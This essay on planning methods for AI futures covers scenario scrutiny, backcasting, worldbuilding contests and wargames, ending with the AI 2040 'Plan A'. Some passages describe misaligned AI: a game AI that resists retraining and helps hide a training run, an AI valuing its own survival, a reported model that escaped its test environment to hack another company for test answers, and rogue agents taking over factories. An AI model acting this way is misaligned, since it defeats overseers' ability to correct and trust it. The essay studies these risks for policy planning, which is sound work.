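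The published ending still partly has this problem. In December 2027 China fears that America will soon have an insurmountable lead. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss the options, and then nothing happens. Alexander argued elsewhere that a country about to come second in a race to superintelligence has a strong incentive to do something drastic. China's restraint is therefore one of the ending's lucky breaks, and a reader applying the equilibrium test would question it.

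The ending avoids loss of control and war, but it leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in command of the superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that this group would hand power back to democratic institutions, but also that it would keep power indefinitely. The treaty also couldn't work as a public plan, because no Chinese government would knowingly sign an agreement that led to its own overthrow.

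### Scenario scrutiny

The team planned to give its own recommendations in a later scenario, which became *AI 2040*. While writing it, they described a use of the forward method called scenario scrutiny, which doesn't depend on predicting the future correctly. It means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible sequence of events in which the policy improves the outcome. The AI Futures Project thinks many AGI policies fail this test, and has described six weaknesses it can expose.

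Writing out a scenario step by step can show that a proposal has little content. For example, an author who describes the first year of a democratic, multinational project to develop AGI must decide which countries join, who controls the compute and what happens when members disagree. If the author has no answers, the proposal was mostly an appeal to widely shared values.

Some plans rest on a bad analogy with earlier waves of automation, which created new kinds of work. A government might respond to AGI with retraining programmes, but AGI, unlike earlier machines, can also learn the work people would move to. In a concrete story, displaced office workers retrain for manual jobs while the AIs that replaced them start doing robotics research. The retrained workers may then lose their new jobs too.

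The slogan "beat China" has a different fault, which is that its supporters often don't say what should happen after victory. The essay quotes the writer Gwern asking what America would do with a one-year lead once China had begun a national emergency programme to catch up. America could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. These choices lead to very different worlds.

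A story may also work only because somebody in it ignores their incentives. A writer who proposes an international safety agreement can easily forget that the signatories would otherwise be racing and will probably look for ways to break out of the agreement. The equilibrium test helps here, and so does asking what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry.

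The team found an inconsistency in their draft. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but neither would trust the other without verification, and much of the necessary technology didn't exist. *AI 2027* had already explained that inspectors can fairly easily confirm that chips are switched off, but then both countries lose the use of them. To keep the chips running, each side would need tamper-resistant devices that report what the other's chips are doing. So the team added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", to an earlier part of the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do in real life, since the work has to start years before anyone signs a treaty.

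The last weakness is that a policy can work as intended and still miss the main problem. The essay's example is legal liability for AI developers.

### Putting liability into the story

Suppose that in 2026 Congress makes AI developers strictly liable, so that they must pay for harm their AI causes even if they took reasonable care. The law might well change what happens in July 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside testers get the model only a week before its release and find that, with some extra training, it could guide amateurs in making a biological weapon. OpenBrain might delay the release or keep the model off the market if it risked owing enormous damages.

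The law seems less likely to change the vote in October. OpenBrain is only using Agent-4 internally, so there are no injured customers who could sue. If the company keeps using Agent-4 and loses control, there may be no court left to award damages. Shutting Agent-4 down would mean giving up its lead to DeepCent. Officials on the committee also want to win the race, and would probably protect the company from any lawsuit that threatened to slow it down.

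A supporter of liability could reply that this is the wrong story. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will survive and can make developers pay for the risks they create. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and sees it as a benefit of the method, because the debate can then turn to which future is more plausible. It objects to people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability as the answer.

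Supporters could also say that liability was meant to solve only part of the problem. For modest policies like this, the essay suggests finding a story in which the policy changes the outcome, then asking how likely and how contrived that story is. In one such story, AI progresses slowly, an accident kills a few people, and the lawsuit that follows makes every developer more careful. That could happen only if the accident came early and the courts moved faster than the technology.

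### What a pass is worth

The AI Futures Project admits that the method has drawbacks. A writer can't easily say in a story that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which events the writer is confident about. Readers also can't see which details the argument depends on, and they may waste time disputing trivial ones. A busy official can scan a list of principles much faster than a narrative. Writers can also become too confident that a future will happen because they have described it vividly, or plan too closely around it.

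For these reasons the project recommends footnotes and supplements, outside reviewers, and several scenarios that start from different conditions. It also distinguishes scrutiny, which tests and improves a particular plan, from the scenario planning that governments do.

A plan that fails the test has a serious problem, because even its supporters can't describe how it would work. Passing shows only that the policy helps in at least one plausible future, and it could be useless or harmful in others. The project compares this to a building contract, where a client can reasonably reject bidders who have no blueprint but still has to compare the remaining bids. A blueprint for AI policy is harder to judge, because whoever wrote the plan usually also chose the future in which it succeeds.

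## Working backwards from a good outcome

A planner who writes a scenario forwards can steer it towards a preferred ending without admitting it. Backcasting makes the planner state that ending at the start and work backwards from it. The planner can still be too optimistic, but the optimism has to be in the intermediate steps, where readers can look for it.

### The procedure

The planner first describes the end state precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had been reached, then lists the conditions it depends on. For each condition, the planner asks what must be true just before it can hold. The answers are earlier conditions, and the planner asks the same question of those, until every line of reasoning ends in something a particular person or institution could do now.

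Suppose the goal is that by 2045 many countries share the gains from advanced AI and no one group controls the strongest systems. This needs to be more specific before we can plan from it. For example, the goal could be that at least 100 countries receive a guaranteed share of the profits from AI, and that no company, government or faction can retrain the strongest systems without the consent of several others. The steps below work backwards from that outcome, and both the steps and their dates are only illustrative.

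| By | What must be true | Why the later stage needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | Many countries share the profits, and no one group controls the strongest AI | This is the end state |
| 2040 | Payments and inspections have survived at least one serious dispute between members | Nobody can rely on a guarantee that has never been under strain |
| 2035 | The leading AI countries have signed an agreement on profits and control | New institutions need several years to start working |
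| 2032 | Inspectors can check how others use their chips, and the leaders still need something from other countries, such as chipmaking machines | Leaders won't sign what they can't check, and have less reason to share once they need nobody |
| 2027 | Several governments start a joint fund that buys shares in AI companies, and pay engineers to develop inspection devices | Both jobs take years |

The most useful result of this chain is a deadline for the hard bargaining, which has to happen while the leading countries still need goods from the others. A government working forwards might start the fund and put off the bargaining until AI profits were large enough to argue about. By then the leading countries might be able to make everything they need at home, and the others would have nothing to bargain with.

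Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed the fund and thought that shared ownership would give every member a financial interest in a safe transition. They also saw that it could backfire, because a country that earns money from AI companies may become less willing to adopt costly safety rules. So the chain needs another requirement, perhaps that the fund's managers have no role in safety regulation.

The weakest step in the chain is the 2035 agreement. The planner included it because the next stage requires it, which is no reason to think the leaders would sign. After working backwards, the planner therefore has to go through the chain again from the beginning and ask whether each actor would take the next step.

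Rough arithmetic shows how much one weak step matters. There are four steps from 2027 to 2045. If the agreement had a 40 per cent chance and each of the other three steps had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about 20 per cent of the time (0.8³ × 0.4). A second way of dividing control, independent of the first and just as likely to work, would raise the chance of getting past that step to 64 per cent, and of completing all four to about 33 per cent. Perfecting the fund, or any other step that already has good odds, would help much less.

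### Six routes to a safe arrival

*What success looks like*, by Hobbhahn and colleagues, presents six success stories as separate routes to a good outcome and lists measures that would make each more likely.

In the accident scenario, AI runs supply chains and drives cars by 2040, but the public takes little interest in its safety. Then a finance firm's AI exploits a loophole and makes a fortune while causing an unprecedented market crash, and the recession destroys hundreds of millions of jobs. Safety advocates use the outcry to win strict rules. Companies must put their most capable systems through many tests and must not use them for trading or weapons. Development slows, alignment research attracts more money and talent, and researchers find much better methods. Most of the helpful measures on the list, such as auditing firms and a larger field of researchers, would have to exist before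 the crash for anyone to make good use of the crash.

Hobbhahn and colleagues modelled this scenario on nuclear power, which might be less regulated and more widely used today if there had been no accidents. They thought the scenario somewhat unlikely, but more likely than those in which alignment is easy or many safeguards work in combination. One reader objected that after a trading disaster, governments would probably restrict AI only in trading, and companies could keep building ever-larger models for everything else.

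Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, are on the lists for three of the six stories, more than any other measure. International treaties are on two. A funder who doesn't know which story is most likely might therefore start with red teams, although Hobbhahn and colleagues didn't estimate how much difference any of the measures would make.

The essay was vaguest about the end state. One reader asked what would happen if the first aligned system belonged to bad people, or to well-meaning people who had no idea what to do with it. Another asked how stable success would be. One of the five writers replied that the most realistic outcome was a mixture of norms, organisations and rival powers that never felt fully stable, and that they saw no realistic scenario more stable than the nuclear weapons situation seems today. Anyone working backwards from that outcome would need to plan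 how to keep the peace between rival powers as well as how to build a safe AI system.

### The worldbuilding contest

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Worldbuilding is the craft of inventing a detailed and coherent fictional world, and the contest asked the public to describe how the world could reach a set end state. Under the rules, the year is 2045 and AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

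To explain how the world got there, entrants had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for each year. Gaps counted against an entry, and the organisers disqualified any timeline that covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life and made a piece of art, music or video. Finally, they answered 14 sets of questions, including how the world had kept AGI under control, how it had avoided an arms race, and how long the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent could expect to live.

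Entries to the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding competition had to be plausible and aspirational, but they didn't have to be probable. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. The organisers chose 20 finalists and invited the public to comment on them before announcing the winners.

Mako, a designer from Auckland who worked alone, won FLI's Worldbuilding Contest (Jones, 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). In Mako's world, people who refuse life-saving pills can live in low-tech communities, and others welcome them if they change their minds. A team from two Cambridge research centres shared second place (CSER, 2022, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*). In their world, people deal with a single central AI through friendly humanoid "Avatars" that work as teachers, doctors and companions. Mako's world would need institutions that protect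 people who opt out, while the Cambridge team's would need a way to settle who may give orders to a system that everyone depends on.

The finalist Jackson Wagner paid more attention than most to the first steps. In Wagner's scenario, governments begin by improving how they make decisions, using prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, and liquid democracy, in which voters can delegate their votes. Countries copy the reforms because they want to grow as fast as their rivals, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. A more competent civilisation recognises the danger of misaligned AI and agrees on a plan only after these reforms. This gives governments a selfish reason to start, but it also requires AI to develop slowly enough for several countries to rebuild their political systems first.

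Some readers objected to the ground rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so they thought no story that followed the rules could be plausible. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that the team had deliberately changed one thing at a time, and that a fast takeoff wasn't certain. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave about a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive more than five years after AGI. By that estimate, the contest was set in one of the less likely futures, which is allowed in worldbuilding but limits what planners can learn from the results.

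Another reader feared that contestants would put AI on "easy mode", for instance by assuming that alignment was simple. The warning applies to backcasting in general. People asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid would have written about a virus that wasn't very infectious and vaccines that worked better than the real ones. A government that relied on those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to wreck the economy but too mild to control the disease. The proposed remedy was to let entrants describe extremely difficult actions, but require them to be realistic about everything that nobody can choose.

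That is a better test of a plan than asking whether it sounds ambitious. In the chain above, it is acceptable to assume that governments sign a treaty against the odds, because they can choose to sign, but not that the inspection devices turn out to be easy to build, which no one can choose.

### Tools and decentralised defence

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, developed just two futures in detail instead of holding a contest. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, using interviews and several rounds of comments from 13 contributors to each. The institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* describes them as plausible futures for 2035 and starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

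In the first future, called Tool AI, people get many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI from powerful systems that are often narrow and have little ability to act on their own. Scientists and doctors work faster, but humans still make the judgements. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots, and pay dividends to citizens.

Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. A reader who had surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised, because only one of 39 respondents had voted to ban AI agents. The Foresight Institute replied that people saw Tool AI mainly as an interim solution, which would let society prepare better for AGI and still build it later.

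It is hard to give companies a reason to stop at tools when customers will pay for agents that do the whole job. Anthony Aguirre, one of the contributors, has argued for preventing uncontrollable AGI, at least for a while. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* combines this with building many other forms of AI and the institutions to manage them. Working backwards from Tool AI therefore leads fairly quickly to a law or treaty that somebody has to enforce, and to the same problem of getting the leaders to sign.

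The second future is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Many groups develop technology from the bottom up, prioritising whatever makes attacks and disasters less damaging. Some of the first steps pay for themselves. Communities install solar panels and batteries that earn money by helping to stabilise the grid and can run independently when it fails. The most successful projects in the story sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it.

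A reader who liked that reasoning still pointed out that batteries currently cost far too much to store several days of power, and that growing food under artificial light is also expensive. The scenario acknowledges that rich communities could afford much better protection than poor ones. A bigger gap is that local resilience, such as having its own electricity supply, can get a town through a cyberattack but doesn't stop one company from controlling the most powerful AI systems.

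Unlike the contest, Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* lets outsiders check whether the world is moving toward either of its two futures. It links both futures to Metaculus forecasting questions about important milestones, and the questions stay open until 2030. If forecasters give an early milestone a very low probability, supporters of that future know where they need a better plan.

### A final society or a way station

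Each of these exercises required deciding how much of the future to specify. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, the 2026 survey, distinguishes visions of a specific destination from visions of a process for producing good outcomes.

One destination in the survey is "stratified utopia", which divides the universe between different human values. People who care about family, parties and sacred places mostly want Earth and its surroundings, while people who want to create as much happiness as possible care more about distant galaxies. In principle each group could get about 99 per cent of what it wants. In a "cosmic bargain", humanity permanently accepts a limited part of the universe and leaves the rest to AI.

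Some of the reasons for choosing a goal are practical. Wehner (2025) argues in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe* that thinking about the end goal is essential for steering towards it. A definite goal also helps planners see what could go wrong. For example, stratified utopia works only if people's values remain different enough and nobody captures the process that divides up the resources, so planners can start asking how to protect that process. And if humans are quickly losing their influence over events, AI systems or a small ruling group may choose for a generation that refuses to choose.

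The objection is that people have been confidently wrong about morality before. Many old utopias now look dreadful, and some ideas that seemed obviously right a century ago now seem monstrous. A society that used superintelligence to make its values permanent might have no way to correct them.

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a nearly ideal future, though nobody has yet decided what that future is. People would be safe from extinction and still able to change course. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests keeping options open by delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, and by preventing autocracy after AGI. People with very different values could support this, since none would have to give up their ideals in advance.

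Critics doubt that anyone can postpone the big decisions for long. Preventing catastrophe would probably require settling questions about global government, space settlement and the powers of AI that viatopia is supposed to leave open. Somebody would also have to keep the intermediate state from gradually becoming permanent, and decide when people had reflected enough. A rule against permanent rules would also seem to be permanent itself. Defenders can point to constitutions, which are hard but not impossible to change, although the survey expresses doubt that this fully resolves the problem.

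The disagreement would affect the profit-sharing agreement in the earlier chain. Someone aiming for a final society might fix each country's share permanently, so that no later government could take it away. Someone aiming for viatopia would probably want members to review the shares every ten years. But each review would give the strongest member a chance to rewrite the agreement in its own favour.

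The intermediate target seems better for planning the next decade or two, because it leaves people able to recover from more mistakes. It still has to be specific, since "keep our options open" is no easier to work backwards from than "AI benefits everyone". A usable version would specify who can change the agreement, how many others must consent, and what stops a powerful member from ignoring them.

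### Missing first steps

Visions that skip the transition can still describe what follows in great detail. *What Success Might Look Like* describes a morning in the life of Alice, who runs a superintelligence company. Her AI assistant has spent the night working out how to explain the company's research to her, and other companies' AIs check its plans. A human official also questions it, more to keep its values in line with what people approve of than to catch it lying. The essay shows fairly clearly how someone might direct a machine she can't fully understand.

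But the story assumes an international institution that manages the risks of AI, enough cooperation that nobody is planning a war, and solutions to the main technical problems. Its author says the aim isn't to explain how these came about. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, though a government would most need that explanation.

Leaders of AI companies usually leave out even more. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk tend to describe a good future in terms of cured diseases, clean energy and greater wealth, without saying who will hold power. Visions based on abundance have a related problem. People may have little reason to fight over a slightly larger share once everyone is rich, but just before then there could be a "last scramble" in which each side tries to get ahead while it still can. *Summary of our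 Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* says that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive, and that the best plan still amounted to asking AI what to do and hoping property rights hold.

None of the exercises in this section avoids the problem completely. The d/acc future comes closest, at least for energy, because it identifies first steps that somebody could profit from taking. Wagner's entry also starts with actions that governments could choose, and the contest's timeline made every team fill in the years between the present and 2045, but the rules ruled out a great war during that time. Hobbhahn and colleagues named many useful measures without saying who should take them first, and Tool AI depends on restraint that companies have little reason to show. *AI 2040* addresses the dangerous years more directly, describing step by step how American and Chinese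 action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The 2026 survey recommends working out the actors, institutions and order of events for each vision, though it doesn't offer a path of its own. It also finds that speeding up the development of tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking agreements would be a useful first step toward nearly all of them. A foundation could start funding these tools now without choosing which final society to aim for. Rival governments might use them to reach an agreement or just to bargain harder, depending on how their leaders behave under pressure.

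## Role-playing the decisions

An author who writes a scenario alone has to decide what everyone in it does, and may miss a move that would be obvious to a real president or chief executive. A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play that divides these decisions among participants, who act for governments, companies or AI systems, while an organiser decides the results.

The method comes from military wargames, which go back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) recommends it when the outcome depends on several parties in conflict and nobody has a full list of what they might do. The paper cites experiments in which both experts and novices predicted decisions in a conflict very poorly when researchers simply asked them to imagine being on the other side. People who took on the roles and dealt with one another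 predicted the real decisions much better. An AI game is harder for its players because it usually covers months or years and involves a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### How an exercise runs

The format varies from one series to another. Intelligence Rising began among researchers in Cambridge and Oxford. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts partway through the *AI 2027* story, and RAND's "Day After" exercises put players in a White House crisis meeting.

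| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of players | 8–12 | 8–14 | 10–16 |
| Length | About four and a half hours | Three to four hours | Two hours |
| Roles | American and Chinese governments and technology companies | Governments, an AI company, its safety team, the public and the AIs | Senior American national security officials |
| Time covered by a turn | Two years | One to three months | A crisis meeting, then another about a week later |

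Players pursue the goals of their role, even if they would personally prefer something else. They know the public events of the game and their own side's secrets. In the early games that Avin and colleagues ran, players could negotiate each turn before taking private and public actions. The organiser, usually called the facilitator, judged whether each action worked, sometimes using random numbers, and described how the world had changed.

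Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious. They said about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. This helps keep the game's future from being too normal, which is also a risk when writing forward scenarios.

Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players discuss how well they served their roles, what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues consider this discussion crucial, partly because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

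### One turn

Suppose a game has reached March 2029. The American president has to decide whether to offer China a six-month halt to the training of more capable models. The chief executive of the leading American company has seen test results suggesting that its newest model hides some of its actions, but hasn't told the president. The Chinese leader knows that spies copied that model last turn. The person playing the AI knows from a card that the AI will resist retraining.

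The president offers the halt. China asks to put inspectors in American data centres, but the chief executive objects that they would steal trade secrets. The two governments settle for exchanging electricity records from the largest sites. Then the players write down their private actions. China keeps working on the stolen model. The chief executive divides a new training run among small sites that the agreement doesn't cover. The AI player helps conceal the run because nobody will be supervising that hardware closely.

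The facilitator gives American intelligence a 30 per cent chance of noticing the company's run and rolls a ten-sided die, on which 1, 2 or 3 means discovery. It lands on 7. The public update reports that the halt has begun, and the president starts the next turn believing it is working.

In the discussion afterwards, the president learns that an American company broke the agreement too. An American author working alone might have remembered to have China cheat but forgotten about the company. Drafters of a real agreement could respond by covering small sites and giving each government more authority over its own companies. But the result also depends on the 30 per cent chance of detection that the facilitator chose. At 90 per cent, the president would probably have caught the company, and the players might have concluded that such agreements are easy to police.

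### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of research on how to study AI's future. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), first published in 2019, compares the available methods. Fiction has to entertain and tends to give AI a robot body. Experts writing from a single discipline make good arguments but poor predictions, and surveys record what people believe but not why. Avin thought participatory methods such as role-play were perhaps the most promising, provided they were realistic and drew on data and several disciplines.

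Avin tried an unstructured AI role-play in July 2017 with two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A larger group turned it into a game with fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game works and what happened in 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team can take two policy actions of any kind the players think of. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. Teams may keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves everyone's moves at once, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. With only two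 policy actions, an American team worried about the next election may use both on that and have none left for AI safety.

The tree ends with AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that builds it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often build it on the last turn, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system, all three systems would be safe only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

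Five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups: sixteen for university courses, academic groups or student groups, seven for think tanks or other nonprofits, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies, two for insurers, and three for other groups. In at least ten games, most of the players already worked in AI development or governance.

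Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, though they give no figure for how often games ended well. They report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity chose to cheat.

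Games ended better when governments shared safety research, agreed on common regulation, or paused before the last stage of the tree to check that AI was safe. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and signed a treaty with strict verification, though even then they usually had to roll for safety. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, which often helped but was never enough by itself.

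No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. So the pauses that helped came earlier, before anyone had a finished system to hold back. *AI 2027* had similar trouble making a late slowdown work. The game format may partly explain the teams' choices, since players in the last few minutes want to see what happens and won't suffer the consequences. But many of these players knew the arguments for caution, and some had spent the game making them.

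Many bad endings began when a team that was about to lose attacked the leader, often through computer networks, because it saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across the games. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team seized Taiwan's chip factories. The facilitators came to believe that a treaty must guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments before anyone finishes the race. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as Western countries kept their autonomy.

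### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says the group has run an exercise more than 30 times. It begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose this date as the last point at which the story felt like anything close to a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme moves, and the project wanted to see which ones players would choose. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a later version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can work like a remote employee. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays every role that has no player and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

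Unlike Intelligence Rising, this exercise has someone play the AI. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, recalls rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler also noted that no human player can come up with the plans of a superintelligence. If the AI loses a game, it may only be because the person playing it ran out of ideas.

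Most games end with someone developing superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few games the conflict has grown into a third world war. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

The AI Futures Project says that the exercises informed *AI 2027* and its thinking about how AGI might arrive. In its essay on scenario scrutiny, it adds that the exercises produce stories roughly in equilibrium, because each player follows the incentives of one role. A game therefore automatically performs part of the incentive check, though imperfectly, because players have about half an hour for decisions that a ministry might study for weeks. In Intelligence Rising, government teams often struggled to think of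 effective regulation, and real officials with expert advice might have done better.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's researchers expect the American government to deal with AGI more by reacting to crises than by making policy in advance, and they use games to find out what it would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator acted as National Security Advisor.

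The first turn opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Experts brief the players, who discuss what to recommend to the president. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

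In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw little chance of doing both, so wrongly accusing China in the first turn could have lost them the partner they needed in the second.

Players therefore asked for a faster way to trace attacks and analyse AI models, probably with help from AI companies. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, but doubted that the government could. The government would need to know which machines were in use and have their manufacturers' cooperation, and the machines might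 need to have physical off switches already built in.

These findings are practical, and a government could start work on some of them now. But all the players are on the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would answer a request for help. The crisis also happens whatever the players do, though in some runs RAND adds a backcasting discussion of what could have prevented it.

RAND's two-hour format needs no preparation, which makes it easy to repeat. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page gives the total as in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report from the series, describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create.

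### Who plays and who decides

Role-play is most useful for showing people reactions they hadn't planned for. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to test their strategies in a game about rapid AI progress. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, threats to the food supply and the great powers' moves repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass campaigns also struggled, because governments that feared war and unrest cracked down on them. A campaigner writing a scenario alone could easily have left out the government's response.

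Other results are weaker evidence because of who was playing. Groups found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is some evidence of how these players imagine China, but very little evidence of what the Chinese government would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

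RAND recruited more people with relevant experience. Seven of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former senior government leaders and ten were current or former staff, but the other 33 were analysts. One of the four groups had no senior leaders.

The organisers' beliefs also influence what happens in a game. In Intelligence Rising, governments usually reacted too late to new technology, but the designers had written the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They had also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that the political world would stay recognisable. They say that they discuss this bias after every game, and that real progress has since been closer to the game's pace than they expected. That is a fair defence of the speed, but it doesn't justify the rule about governments.

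Comparing games is difficult too. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators sometimes made different rulings on important matters, such as whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI was. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also designed the game and helped write the study. To reduce bias, a colleague who hadn't run any games asked each facilitator to list their observations separately before the group discussed them.

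Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this and describe the game as mainly a way of teaching people about AI risk. They want other teams to build games so that researchers can compare results. Repeating one scenario with new players, as RAND does, is a good start, although Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs. Someone testing a plan for AI could go further by running the plan's opening years many times, under facilitators who disagree about how easy cheating is to detect. If players kept breaking the agreement under every facilitator, the plan would need a better way to deal with cheating.

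## AI 2040: Plan A, from the crisis to the handover

*AI 2040* describes how the world could delay superintelligence until 2040 and reach it safely. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on it and published it on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. Scott Alexander contributed some of the text but is not listed as an author. The team calls the course it recommends "Plan A".

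*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends policies and tries to predict what would follow if governments adopted them, which the team doesn't expect. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and hoped other people would write rival plans in as much detail.

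*Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the story assumes America is wise and far-sighted. Other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them. The plan therefore has to pass the equilibrium test for China but not for the United States. The team expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, but the story doesn't explain how a president would overcome their opposition.

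### From alarm to agreement

The story begins much like *AI 2027*, with superintelligence due in 2030. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming events convinces the American government that it is losing control of AI. Alexander compares them to the shock that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos gave Washington in 2026. Kokotajlo has pointed to another real incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

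AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic proposals. The new president must choose a policy in 2029. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the alternatives to Plan A, which range from racing ahead to shutting AI development down.

The president would like to slow down but fears that China would use the time to overtake America, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China has similar fears about social disruption and loss of control, and it also has reason to agree because it is losing the race. In the story's 2029, America has better AI and much more compute, which will keep widening the gap. A deal that brings the two countries level is better for China than continuing the race.

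The agreement takes effect in stages, as *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* sets out. Each country declares where its compute is. Then the whole world pauses the training of new models, though people can keep using existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centres that each side's inspectors can monitor. Other countries have little say in the rules but promise to follow them, and in return they get access to the AI systems, some of the data centres and a share of the wealth. Each government still regulates its own companies, so the deal doesn't create a world regulator.

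### The four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

To gain time, Plan A would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving each year but at a pace people can follow. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The main purpose is to prevent loss of control. Kokotajlo thinks it is obvious that three months is too little time to learn how to build a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values. Developers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide the fault until it is too late to fix. Researchers might also have to abandon a training run and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. Making AI safe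 can also take extra time.

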